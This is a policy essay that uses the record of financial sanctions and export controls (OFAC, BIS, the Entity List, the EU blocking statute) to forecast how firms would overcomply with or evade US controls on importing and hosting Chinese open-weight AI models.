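# How firms would respond to controls on importing and hosting AI models: evidence from financial sanctions

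## Controls on AI models and what overcompliance means

Controls on AI models are government rules about which models firms may bring into a country, run there, or offer to people abroad. In 2026 the US government applied such a rule to two American models, and officials argued for months about whether to apply others to Chinese models. Governments usually rely on companies to carry out these rules by refusing the customers and dropping the products they cover, but companies do not always do exactly what the rules require. Some give up business that remains legal, some look for ways around the rules, and some obey the laws of a foreign country.

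Governments have long used financial sanctions, which forbid dealings with named foreign people, companies or countries, and private firms do much of the work of enforcing them. The largest banks routinely check wire transfers against the US government's lists, as the law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier notes in *Sanctions Overcompliance* (2023). Nobody has comparable experience with controls on AI models, so the sanctions record is the obvious place to look for evidence of how firms would respond, though banks and AI firms differ in ways that sometimes make the comparison unreliable.

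### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone without the file has to use the model through someone who has it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, meaning that they don't release the files and instead sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the files. Hedlin explains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that some of these models need specialised hardware and others run on a personal device. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

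A government could step in at several points as one such model, Alibaba's Qwen, passes from developer to user. Alibaba trains Qwen and publishes the weights in a repository, a public website such as Hugging Face from which people download models. A cloud host, a company that runs software for others on its own machines, copies the weights and charges customers to use the model. A routing service such as OpenRouter gives customers a single point of access to many models and passes each request to a host. Airbnb, a user at the end of this chain, has Qwen in its customer service agent and says its Chinese models "run only through approved US-based service providers". Thomson Reuters, the news and information company, retrained Qwen and runs the result on its own infrastructure rather than through a host. Both cases come from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs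 forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

An order to the developer is the strongest control on a closed model. It does little against a foreign open-weight model, because the developer loses control once it publishes the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this point. An order to repositories would stop new downloads from the sites it reached but leave existing copies in place. A rule for cloud hosts would affect Airbnb but not Thomson Reuters. Routing services each serve many customers, and the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October 2026, by volume of text processed, were Chinese. Only a rule on users would cover everyone, but the government would have to find them to enforce it.

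Chinese models in use are hard to find. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that carries no sign of where the model came from. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model, so a programmer could be using a Chinese model without having chosen it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that American firms already used Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track.

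The comparison with banks is weakest for models whose weights a firm already holds. Each transfer of dollars abroad ordinarily needs a bank, so a bank that learns of a new sanction can stop the next payment. A firm that has the weights can keep using them without anyone's permission, as long as it has computers to run them on, which it may own.

### Import, hosting and export controls

An import control limits bringing a foreign product into the country. The closest American precedents concern hardware, such as the federal government's move in December 2025 to restrict new foreign-made drone models and components. By then, police departments, farmers and power companies were already flying drones from the Chinese maker DJI. A hosting control limits running a foreign model and offering it to others. For example, an order forbidding American cloud companies to serve Qwen would still let a company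 download the model and run it on its own machines.

Export controls restrict foreigners' access to a country's technology. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Lawyers call the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country a deemed export. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide.

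The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), in the Treasury, is one of two offices that run most of the American rules that matter here. It administers financial sanctions. Americans may have virtually no dealings with a person or company on OFAC's main list unless OFAC licenses them. These are primary sanctions, and they bind Americans and any transaction with an American link. A foreign company's payment has such a link if it passes through a correspondent bank in New York, which is a bank that holds accounts and makes payments for banks in other countries. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners who have no American link, typically with the loss of access to the US financial system. *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (2025), a book chapter, describes both kinds.

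The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. For a given item, such as a chip, a program or a piece of technical know-how, BIS decides who needs a licence based on where the item is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. Its rule of 19 November 2026, for example, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An export control therefore restricts only dealings in the item it covers, whereas a sanction restricts nearly every dealing with the person it names.

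BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled US items without a licence. The list governs what goes to these parties, not what they give away, though it is easy to mistake for a sanctions list. Anyone can therefore download the newest model from Zhipu, which is on the list. Yet *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) said that listing Chinese laboratories would "effectively block American access to their technology" without a licence. If company lawyers took the same view, a listing would end much use that remains lawful. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

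At the start of December 2026, no federal rule generally barred American companies from using Chinese models. The administration was considering a softer measure, requiring companies to disclose such use on their websites. Congress faced opposing pressures, as the two House committees had called in November for "durable rules", while on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

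### What counts as overcompliance

Verdier finds no authoritative definition of overcompliance and proposes a broad one. A firm overcomplies when it avoids "an otherwise desirable transaction or activity" connected with a sanctioned country or person, even though the law does not require it to. Modern, targeted US sanctions bar people under US jurisdiction from certain dealings with certain parties, and a firm can go beyond the law on each of these three points. A US bank may end all business with a Russian bank when the sanction covers only correspondent accounts. It may drop an unlisted Russian bank because OFAC has listed one of its shareholders. A European bank may cut off Russian companies to comply with US sanctions that do not bind it.

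Firms could overcomply with controls on AI models in similar ways. A company barred from sending data to DeepSeek's own service might also delete the copy of DeepSeek that it runs in-house. Another might hear that Zhipu is on a list and stop using Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese host might remove Kimi because of a rule that applies only to Americans.

Firms often overcomply in several ways at once. In November 2020 the US government barred Americans from trading the listed securities of certain Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi. The ban applied only to Americans and only to securities, but some American and foreign companies also ended other business with the named firms because they feared for their reputations and were unsure of the legal consequences.

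Alongside his own definition, Verdier quotes one given in 2022 by Alena Douhan, the UN Special Rapporteur on unilateral sanctions. Hers also begins with restraints that go beyond what sanctions require, but it names the motives: de-risking, fear of breaking the rules by accident, worry about reputation or other business risks, and the wish to save on compliance costs. Verdier's definition easily covers a firm that refuses business because it misread the law, but Douhan's list has no obvious place for that mistake. The definition in *A Private-Sector Perspective* expressly includes misunderstanding.

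Overcompliance can be defined as refusing or ending activity that a rule allows in order to avoid the risk or cost of breaking the rule. The definition includes motive because a firm that acts from fear of a rule will respond to changes in the rule, which matters for forecasting. It covers a firm that misreads the law, since that firm is also trying not to break the rule. Reputational motives are harder to classify. The definition covers a company that fears newspapers will call it a sanctions-breaker, but probably not one that refuses business because its customers dislike the country in question.

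De-risking, which often produces overcompliance, means dropping a whole class of customers or countries instead of judging the risk of each one. The US embargoes on Syria and Iran do not cover Syrians and Iranians who live elsewhere, yet a bank in Dubai or Singapore may refuse them an account because of their passports alone.

A chilling effect is broader than either. It is the lawful activity that people give up because they fear a rule or its enforcement, including activity that no firm refuses because nobody asks. If a university laboratory decides against a project on Qwen because it expects a ban, there is no refusal to record.

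Three other kinds of behaviour can look like overcompliance. One is correct obedience to a broad rule. Older American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Iraq covered whole countries, so a bank that turned away a forbidden payment to Havana was obeying the law, and any resulting harm came from the rule. Anthropic's shutdown in June is a borderline case. Foreign users needed a licence to use the models lawfully, but American users did not. By cutting off American users too, Anthropic went further than the rule required, but it had no means of telling the two groups apart and so no safer way to obey. Whether that counts as overcompliance depends on whether it could have sorted users at a bearable cost.

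Firms also leave markets for commercial reasons. Verdier notes that hundreds of multinational companies reportedly left Russia within weeks of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, including firms from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Some left because they feared sanctions, but others may have expected to lose money there, and a count of departures does not separate the two. Finally, a firm may refuse on ethical grounds. Owners who think it wrong to sell to an invading army would refuse even with no rule in force.

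A rough test for the second and third of these is whether the firm would return to the activity if the government credibly promised never to punish it for doing so. An overcomplying firm would return, unlike one that had left for profit or conscience.

### One payment

Even with these distinctions, a case can be hard to classify. Suppose an American company owes $30,000 to a Russian engineering firm. OFAC has not listed the firm or its bank, but last week it listed the firm's chief executive, and Americans may no longer deal with him. The payment instruction to the American company's bank gives names, account numbers, an amount and an invoice number, but does not show who negotiated the contract.

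Refusing the payment is overcompliance if a deputy handled everything, because the payment is then lawful. If the chief executive made the deal himself, the payment may break the law and the refusal may simply be compliance. The bank could find out, but an hour of a lawyer's time costs more than the bank earns on the transfer, so it refuses without asking. As a result, nobody, including the bank, knows whether the refusal was overcompliance or compliance.

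One such case arose in March 2022, when OFAC listed Herman Gref, the head of Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, while Sberbank itself faced only narrower restrictions. Verdier describes a related problem, in which an American runs a Russian joint venture that may lawfully trade with listed Russians, although she may not. She could step aside from those deals, but it is doubtful that OFAC would believe she had stayed out of them while still running the company. A measure of overcompliance that counts refused payments will therefore include some refusals that the law required.

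### Forbidden, abandoned, evaded

A sentence in *A Private-Sector Perspective* puts the difficulty for rule-makers briefly: the content of a sanction "is not always predictive of market behavior." What a rule does to the world has three parts:

effect = F + A − E

F is the forbidden activity that would have taken place without the rule. A is the lawful activity that people abandon because of the rule. E is the forbidden activity that continues through evasion.

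A hypothetical example shows why all three need to be forecast. Suppose 1,000 American companies use Chinese models, and a new rule forbids this to the 200 that run power grids, water systems and banks. Fifty of the 200 keep using a renamed copy. Of the 800 companies the rule doesn't cover, 300 drop their Chinese models to be safe. In total, 450 companies stop using Chinese models (200 + 300 − 50), whereas someone who had read only the rule would have predicted 200. Two thirds of the 450 are companies the government never meant to stop, and a quarter of the intended targets still use Chinese models, so the larger total doesn't mean the rule succeeded.

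The parts also affect one another. Verdier argues that regulators have reasons to leave rules vague, one being that a precise rule can help people evade it. Clearer rules may therefore reduce A but increase E. When established suppliers abandon trade, buyers also build channels that the sanctions do not reach. Russian importers, for example, now get many Western-type goods through Central Asia. Some of that trade is evasion and some is lawful, and trade figures alone are not enough to separate the two.

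Whether A is undesirable depends on what the government wants. The disclosure duty under discussion in Washington would not forbid the use of any model, so F would be zero. Apart from companies that hid their use, the whole effect would be lawful use that companies gave up. People who described the plan to Reuters said officials hoped to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions. For the nearly 200 startups that objected to broad restrictions in the summer, the same lost use would only be harmful. They said that losing cheap models would raise their costs and strengthen the larger vendors, as TechRepublic reported in *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Verdier doubts that current levels of overcompliance are bad from the policymakers' point of view, and sees the harm to innocent third parties as the stronger reason to reduce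 it.

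## Choosing whom the rule reaches, at home and abroad

How much forbidden activity a rule can stop, F in the sum above, depends first on whom the rule binds. A rule for American hosts would reach the companies that run Qwen for Airbnb, but a company in Osaka could keep running it. American law also reaches many companies abroad. Sanctions do this mainly through people and payments, while export controls attach to goods, software and know-how, and still apply when these change hands. Drafters of a control on AI models need to know both kinds of link, because a link that exists for bank transfers may be missing when the product is a file that anyone can copy.

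### Sanctions: people, payments and owners

Primary sanctions bind US persons. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), a guide for foreign companies from the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice, defines these as American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and companies incorporated there along with their foreign branches. A branch is part of the company, whereas a subsidiary is a separate company, so an American bank's London branch must obey OFAC and its British subsidiary usually need not. The programmes on Iran and Cuba also bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. The drafter of a rule on Chinese models would likewise have to choose whether to cover foreign subsidiaries. Under the ordinary definition, an American insurer could not run Kimi but its Irish subsidiary could.

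Payments widen the reach much more. Suppose a German company sells pumps to an Iranian buyer and asks for dollars. The money passes through its bank's correspondent in New York, which breaks the sanction by handling a payment for Iran, even without knowing it. The German company may be liable too, because foreigners may not cause a US person to break sanctions, even if that person does so unwittingly. OFAC can impose civil penalties on those under US jurisdiction without showing that they knew the transaction was forbidden. The French bank BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 over dollar payments of this kind.

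Even a thin link to the United States can bring a foreign firm under US sanctions rules. Toll Holdings, an Australian freight company, settled 2,958 apparent violations for about $6.1 million in 2022 because payments for shipments involving North Korea, Iran and Syria had gone through the US financial system. Swedbank's Latvian subsidiary paid $3.4 million in 2023 because a customer had logged in to its online banking from an internet address in a sanctioned territory and sent payments through American correspondent banks. AI companies also see their users' internet addresses, so a regulator could hold them to the same standard.

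A foreign host of an open-weight model may have no such link. A Japanese company that runs Qwen on its own machines and bills its customers in yen involves no American person or company. If it rents the machines from Amazon or Microsoft, a US rule could bind the cloud company directly. American cloud companies are the nearest thing in AI to New York's correspondent banks, but a host can buy its own computers more easily than an exporter can avoid using dollars.

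Sanctions also spread through ownership. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) treats a company as blocked, meaning that Americans may not deal with it, if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if no list names the company. If one listed investor holds 30 percent of a shipping firm and another holds 20, the firm is blocked, but it would not be if the second sold one percentage point to an unlisted buyer. Control without ownership does not count in most programmes, which is why listing Herman Gref did not by itself block the bank he ran. The same guidance advises Americans to be cautious with firms in which listed people hold a significant minority stake, because OFAC may act against those firms later. This gives banks a reason to avoid even firms well below the 50 percent threshold.

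An ownership test would miss much of what a rule on Chinese models is meant to cover. Anysphere is American and Thomson Reuters is Canadian, but Anysphere's Composer 2 is derived from Kimi and Thomson Reuters's model from Qwen. To reach them, a rule would have to trace where a model's weights came from. It would also need a threshold, like the 50 percent line for ownership, for how much retraining makes a Chinese model someone else's. That threshold would be harder to apply, because shareholdings can be added up from registers, but there is no agreed measure of how much of a model like Qwen remains after retraining.

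Secondary sanctions rest on OFAC's power to impose sanctions, which the three departments distinguish from its power to punish violations. OFAC can sanction foreigners who give a sanctioned person material, financial or technological support. A bank in Istanbul may therefore be put on the sanctions list without breaking any American rule, though the threat deters it only to the extent that it needs access to the United States.

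### Export controls: "the law follows the goods"

That phrase is the departments' summary of export control. An American-made item remains subject to BIS rules wherever it goes. If a distributor in Dubai buys American valves and ships them to Iran, it has re-exported them and needs an American licence, even if it kept them in its warehouse for a year first. Moving an item to a new user or a new use within one foreign country can also require a licence.

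Foreign products can fall under the same rules in two ways. The first is through their American parts. In most cases BIS claims jurisdiction when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of the product's value, or 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. A $10,000 machine built in Korea with $2,400 of controlled American parts is therefore usually outside BIS's jurisdiction if it is shipped to Vietnam, but within it if it is shipped to Iran.

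The second way needs no American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can control an item because its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it. BIS's rules even cover some products of a plant that is itself the product of American technology. Because almost every chip factory uses some American machinery, the rule can bring nearly any chip in the world under American control if it is going to a targeted buyer. BIS applied the rule to the Chinese electronics company Huawei in 2020, and the three firms that then dominated the market for hard disk drives responded differently. Two stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, kept selling and became Huawei's only supplier of the drives. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over those sales, which was then the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history.

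The rules also cover foreigners inside the United States, through deemed exports, as in the June 2026 order to Anthropic. End-use rules require a licence for an item that would otherwise need none if the seller knows the buyer will put it to a forbidden use. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking how the item will be used.

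BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) briefly extended export controls to model weights, requiring a licence for those of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a new direct product rule would also cover weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi could then have needed an American licence to export its own model, because the chip that trained it was made with an American tool. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it removed the classification for weights. The framework had never covered published weights.

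### What a government can use against foreign models

All these links govern things that leave the United States or move around outside it. Qwen and Kimi come into the country, so officials need other instruments to limit them. Some of these would affect Airbnb, which relies on American companies to host the models it uses, differently from Thomson Reuters, which runs its own copy.

| Instrument | Who must act | Airbnb | Thomson Reuters | What US officials did |
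|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Agencies, and their suppliers in the widest form | Affected if it sells to the government | Affected if it sells to the government | Made procurement rules part of the pressure in 2026 |
| Security advisory | Nobody | Free to continue | Free to continue | Weighed one in 2025 and dropped it |
| Supply-chain rule | Whomever the rule names | Could lose Qwen | Could lose Qwen | Circulated drafts in 2025 and dropped them |
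| Entity List entry | Anyone sending items to the listed firm | Free to continue | Free to continue | Weighed entries in 2025, then held off again in 2026 |
| Liability for hosts | Companies that host the model | Depends on its hosts | Probably untouched | Weighed an order in 2025 and dropped it |

A procurement ban can reach beyond what the government itself buys. Section 889 of the defence act for 2019 bars federal agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial part of its systems, even if the equipment is unrelated to the contract. A similar clause for Chinese models would make government contractors choose between using Qwen and selling to federal agencies.

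An advisory, like the disclosure duty, forbids nothing and works only through A. A supply-chain rule is at the other extreme. A 2019 executive order allows the Commerce Department to block transactions in information technology from countries it regards as adversaries, and the department has since used that power against Kaspersky's antivirus software and Chinese components in connected cars. Of the five instruments, a supply-chain rule is best suited to reaching a company that runs the model on its own machines.

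The liability proposal would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. No host can examine a model's billions of parameters and certify that they conceal no harmful behaviour. A large cloud company might charge customers for the risk and keep hosting the models, but for a small host the condition would amount to a ban.

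Most of this history comes from Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relied on unnamed sources. According to them, officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked every proposal in 2025. The idea returned in the summer of 2026, after some of those officials had left and Moonshot AI's latest Kimi model had shown how close Chinese models were to American ones. One source described the approach by then as "slower and more durable" than a ban, with procurement rules, threats of Entity List entries and public pressure on companies that used the models. Another, close to the administration, said that every three to five months leading American laboratories or their allies brought it a plan to ban open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, publicly made a similar accusation. Both opposed a ban, so their account of the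 laboratories' motives deserves some caution. The sequence of proposals is easier to trust because it matches what officials later did.

In August the White House settled its framework for advanced models, leaving out open ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* described a voluntary scheme in which companies submit closed models for review before release, and Chinese laboratories have little reason to join. Officials were still handling restrictions on Chinese models separately. The interagency approval of new Entity List entries, which the administration did not carry out, and the disclosure proposal came later.

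### Does an Entity List entry forbid a download?

Axios and ChinaTechNews.com reported that an entry on the list would cut off American access without a licence. The regulation's wording supports the narrower reading, that the list governs only what goes to the listed firm.

The Entity List's central sentence, in BIS's § 744.16, forbids anyone to "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" the specified items without a licence when a listed entity is a party to the transaction. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the legal basis for the entries, uses the same three terms. An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place inside a foreign country. When a programmer in Ohio downloads Zhipu's GLM from Hugging Face, a file enters the United States and nothing of value goes to Zhipu. The statute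 behind the list has the same limit. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) cites it as authority to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, but not imports.

Under a second provision, the programmer also needs no licence to copy the published weights to a server in Frankfurt. BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* says that software available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination is generally not subject to the export rules, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, carried the same general rule in August 2026. However, some developers publish weights under terms that limit redistribution, and a lawyer would have to check whether such a model counts as published. BIS has also made exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that let a 3D printer make gun parts. It could make another for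 weights, but that would govern exports from the United States, not imports.

An entry does restrict what others can send to the listed company. Suppose the programmer finds a fault in GLM and sends Zhipu a report with some of her employer's unpublished code attached. That is an export to a listed party, and most entries require a licence for every item subject to the export rules, however ordinary. Pasting unpublished technical documents into Zhipu's own online service raises the same problem, and selling chips to Zhipu plainly does too. Paying Zhipu a fee is different because money is not an item under these rules, though the same payment to a company on OFAC's main list would be illegal.

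The list does not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries either. In September 2025 BIS adopted its own version of OFAC's 50 percent rule, but it suspended the rule that November and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Some entries, however, are only addresses, and each of these covers every entity that uses it.

So an entry would leave both Airbnb's and Thomson Reuters' use of the model lawful. A government can write a list that covers imports. China's "unreliable entity list" bars the companies on it from importing and exporting in connection with China, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported. An American rule that broad would need a different legal basis.

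### Informational materials and free speech

The obvious legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the statute behind most financial sanctions and the supply-chain order. But in 1988 Congress denied the president power under the act to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", and in 1994 it clarified that this exception applies regardless of format or means of transmission. The act's examples include publications, films, photographs and compact discs.

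Whether weights belong with them is uncertain. Weights are a finished file that a developer gives to the public, and a language model is in some sense a compressed record of text. But everything Congress listed is something a person reads, watches or listens to, and people don't use weights in any of those ways. OFAC interprets the exception as covering only works that already exist in full, not ones made to order. On that reading, a downloaded copy of Qwen has a better claim to protection than a hosted service that composes a new answer for each customer, so the exception might protect Thomson Reuters better than Airbnb.

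The TikTok cases suggest how courts might respond. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the emergency act to forbid transactions that kept the Chinese-owned video app running in the United States. Two federal judges blocked the orders, in large part because users' videos were informational materials, which the act exempts. Congress passed a separate statute in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. The exemption therefore limits the president's power under the emergency act, but Congress can get around it by passing a new law.

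A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects readers as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment also protects source code for encryption, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, another court agreed that code is speech but upheld a restriction on software for unlocking DVDs, because the restriction was aimed at what the program did.

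Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, since no programmer writes them line by line and they explain little to a reader. A challenger would do better to argue from what the model produces and the public's right to receive it. The outcome would then depend largely on the government's reason for the restriction. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because it was meant to keep data on Americans from a foreign adversary. That reasoning fits DeepSeek's own app, which sends conversations to China. It hardly fits a copy of DeepSeek on a server in Ohio that sends no data elsewhere, so the government would need evidence of another danger, such as sabotage hidden in the weights. A law aimed at the political slant of the model's answers would be the most vulnerable to challenge.

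Advisories and procurement rules raise fewer difficulties of this kind, because the government may express its own views and choose its suppliers. But the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

### The November 2026 rule: reaching into foreign data centres

Washington can reach models and computing power abroad through its controls on chips. A company in Shenzhen that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, and until late 2026 American law largely allowed this. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. It also held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access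 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, recounts this history. The June order to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with BIS's view on software.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows the gap by controlling the chips, without declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A hypothetical data centre in Johor, with Malaysian owners and staff, illustrates the legal argument.

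The first step is jurisdiction over the hardware. Factories in Taiwan make the chips with American technology, so the direct product rule covers them wherever they are. The second step is the end use. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese. BIS had already applied the same headquarters test to chips sold to such companies.

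The third step applies to the Malaysian owners themselves. If they bought the chips lawfully for local banks and take on a Chinese customer two years later, the change of use requires a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Finally, a data centre that was supplying significant computing power to such companies before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

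"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

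If the Johor centre rents 500 H100s to a Chinese games company, the total is 7.9 million and the operator needs no licence. If the same customer rents 300 more in a second building, and the operator has networked the buildings to work as a single system, BIS adds the chips together. The total is then 12.6 million, and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, so the rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server. Retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt.

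The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets reporting conditions. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those five countries. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and the blacklisting of companies there.

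These last provisions work much like secondary sanctions. A Malaysian operator that ignores BIS may be beyond the practical reach of American courts, but it can't easily replace its chips when they age. The similarity reflects the Treasury's influence. According to BIS's own announcement (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its writing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, placed the rule in the context of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

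It is too early to know how far the rule will change behaviour. It is also open to legal challenge on one point, the legality of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions on this "contestable", and an operator that relied on the 2009 advice has a fair complaint. BIS will take public comments until 19 January 2027.

### How other states resist

A government can forbid its companies to obey another country's sanctions. The European Union did so in 1996, after the US Congress passed laws to punish foreigners who invested in Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU's blocking statute prohibits EU companies from complying with the American laws listed in its annex, gives no effect to foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies recover damages from anyone who caused them loss by applying those laws. A company that would suffer serious harm can ask the European Commission for permission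 to comply. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the EU added the restored Iran sanctions to the annex. Total, the French oil company, still abandoned its Iranian gas project that same month. For a company with large American interests, exclusion from the United States was a greater danger than a fine from a European government.

In the leading case, Telekom Deutschland cancelled all its phone and internet contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, days after Washington put the bank back under secondary sanctions in November 2018. Telekom gave no reason, and its parent group earned about half of its revenue in the United States. Bank Melli sued, and in December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can break the EU's blocking statute by complying with American sanctions even when no American authority has ordered it to.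 A company may still end a contract without explanation, but if the evidence suggests on its face that it was obeying the sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason. A court can annul the cancellation unless that would impose disproportionate losses on the company. In deciding whether the losses are disproportionate, the court should consider whether the company had asked the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions.

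The judgment gave customers a real claim, but it also gave companies an incentive to record a commercial reason before they leave. The reasons firms give for leaving are therefore weaker evidence of their motives in Europe than elsewhere. The judgment also didn't remove the underlying problem, since a firm with enough to lose in America can argue this in its defence.

Governments can also build a channel that avoids the link. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company to let Europeans trade with Iran without moving money across the border. A European importer of Iranian pistachios would pay a European exporter of medicine, and a partner body in Iran would settle the matching debts there. INSTEX began with food, medicine and medical devices, which American sanctions already largely allowed, so it mainly addressed overcompliance. It completed one transaction, a shipment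 of medical goods in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023, blaming Iranian obstruction. That may have contributed, but companies also remained unconvinced that trade with Iran was safe, even through a lawful channel with state backing.

China has relied more on retaliation and on controlling what it supplies. Its 2021 rules let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with a foreign law and let injured Chinese companies sue those who comply. China has made more visible use of its unreliable entity list, adding 11 American firms in April 2025 and later suspending the measures under a trade truce. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the suspension would run for another two months. BIS's suspension of its own 50 percent rule runs to the same week in January. The matching dates suggest that each side is holding its measure back as a bargaining chip, and in that sense China's list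 has achieved more than Europe's statute.

Controlling supply has also worked. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered TikTok's owner to sell its American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale. China's Announcement No. 48 concerns the export of model weights. A government that controls weights at the source can prevent the next release, which importing countries cannot do, but it can do nothing about the copies of Qwen and Kimi already on foreign machines. A Chinese control of this kind would also help those in Washington who want American companies to stop relying on Chinese models, without the need for an American rule.

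The slowest form of resistance is to build a substitute. The American military controls GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The European Commission proposed its own satellite system, Galileo, in 1999. The Pentagon objected, and the two sides settled a dispute over frequencies in 2004. Galileo cost about €10 billion of public money before it began service in December 2016, ending Europe's dependence on GPS 17 years after the proposal. Phones around the world now use it alongside GPS.

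Substitutes for chips have come faster but remain less complete. Three years after BIS extended the direct product rule to Huawei, the company sold a phone with an advanced processor made in China. In 2025 BIS warned that the makers of Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably used American technology, so using the chips could break American export rules. The November rule gives a data centre in Johor with Chinese customers a new reason to consider those chips, though the warning may discourage it.

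## Estimating when a firm will do more than the law requires

The reach of a rule settles which firms have to obey it. How much lawful activity disappears as well, A in the sum above, depends on what those firms decide about customers they may still serve. A firm that tracked the law perfectly would drop every forbidden customer and keep every lawful one that made money. Verdier argues that firms cannot do this because they are unsure where the law stops. They instead compare what a transaction earns with the penalty it might bring, discounted by the chance of enforcement. Adding the cost of checking customers gives a decision rule for a whole class of lawful customers. The firm keeps the class if

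m > c + p × q × F

All amounts are per customer per year. The firm earns a margin m from a customer before paying for checks, which cost c. A customer proves to be forbidden despite the checks with probability p, and the authorities find out with probability q. The firm would then lose a total of F, including fines, legal costs and access to markets.

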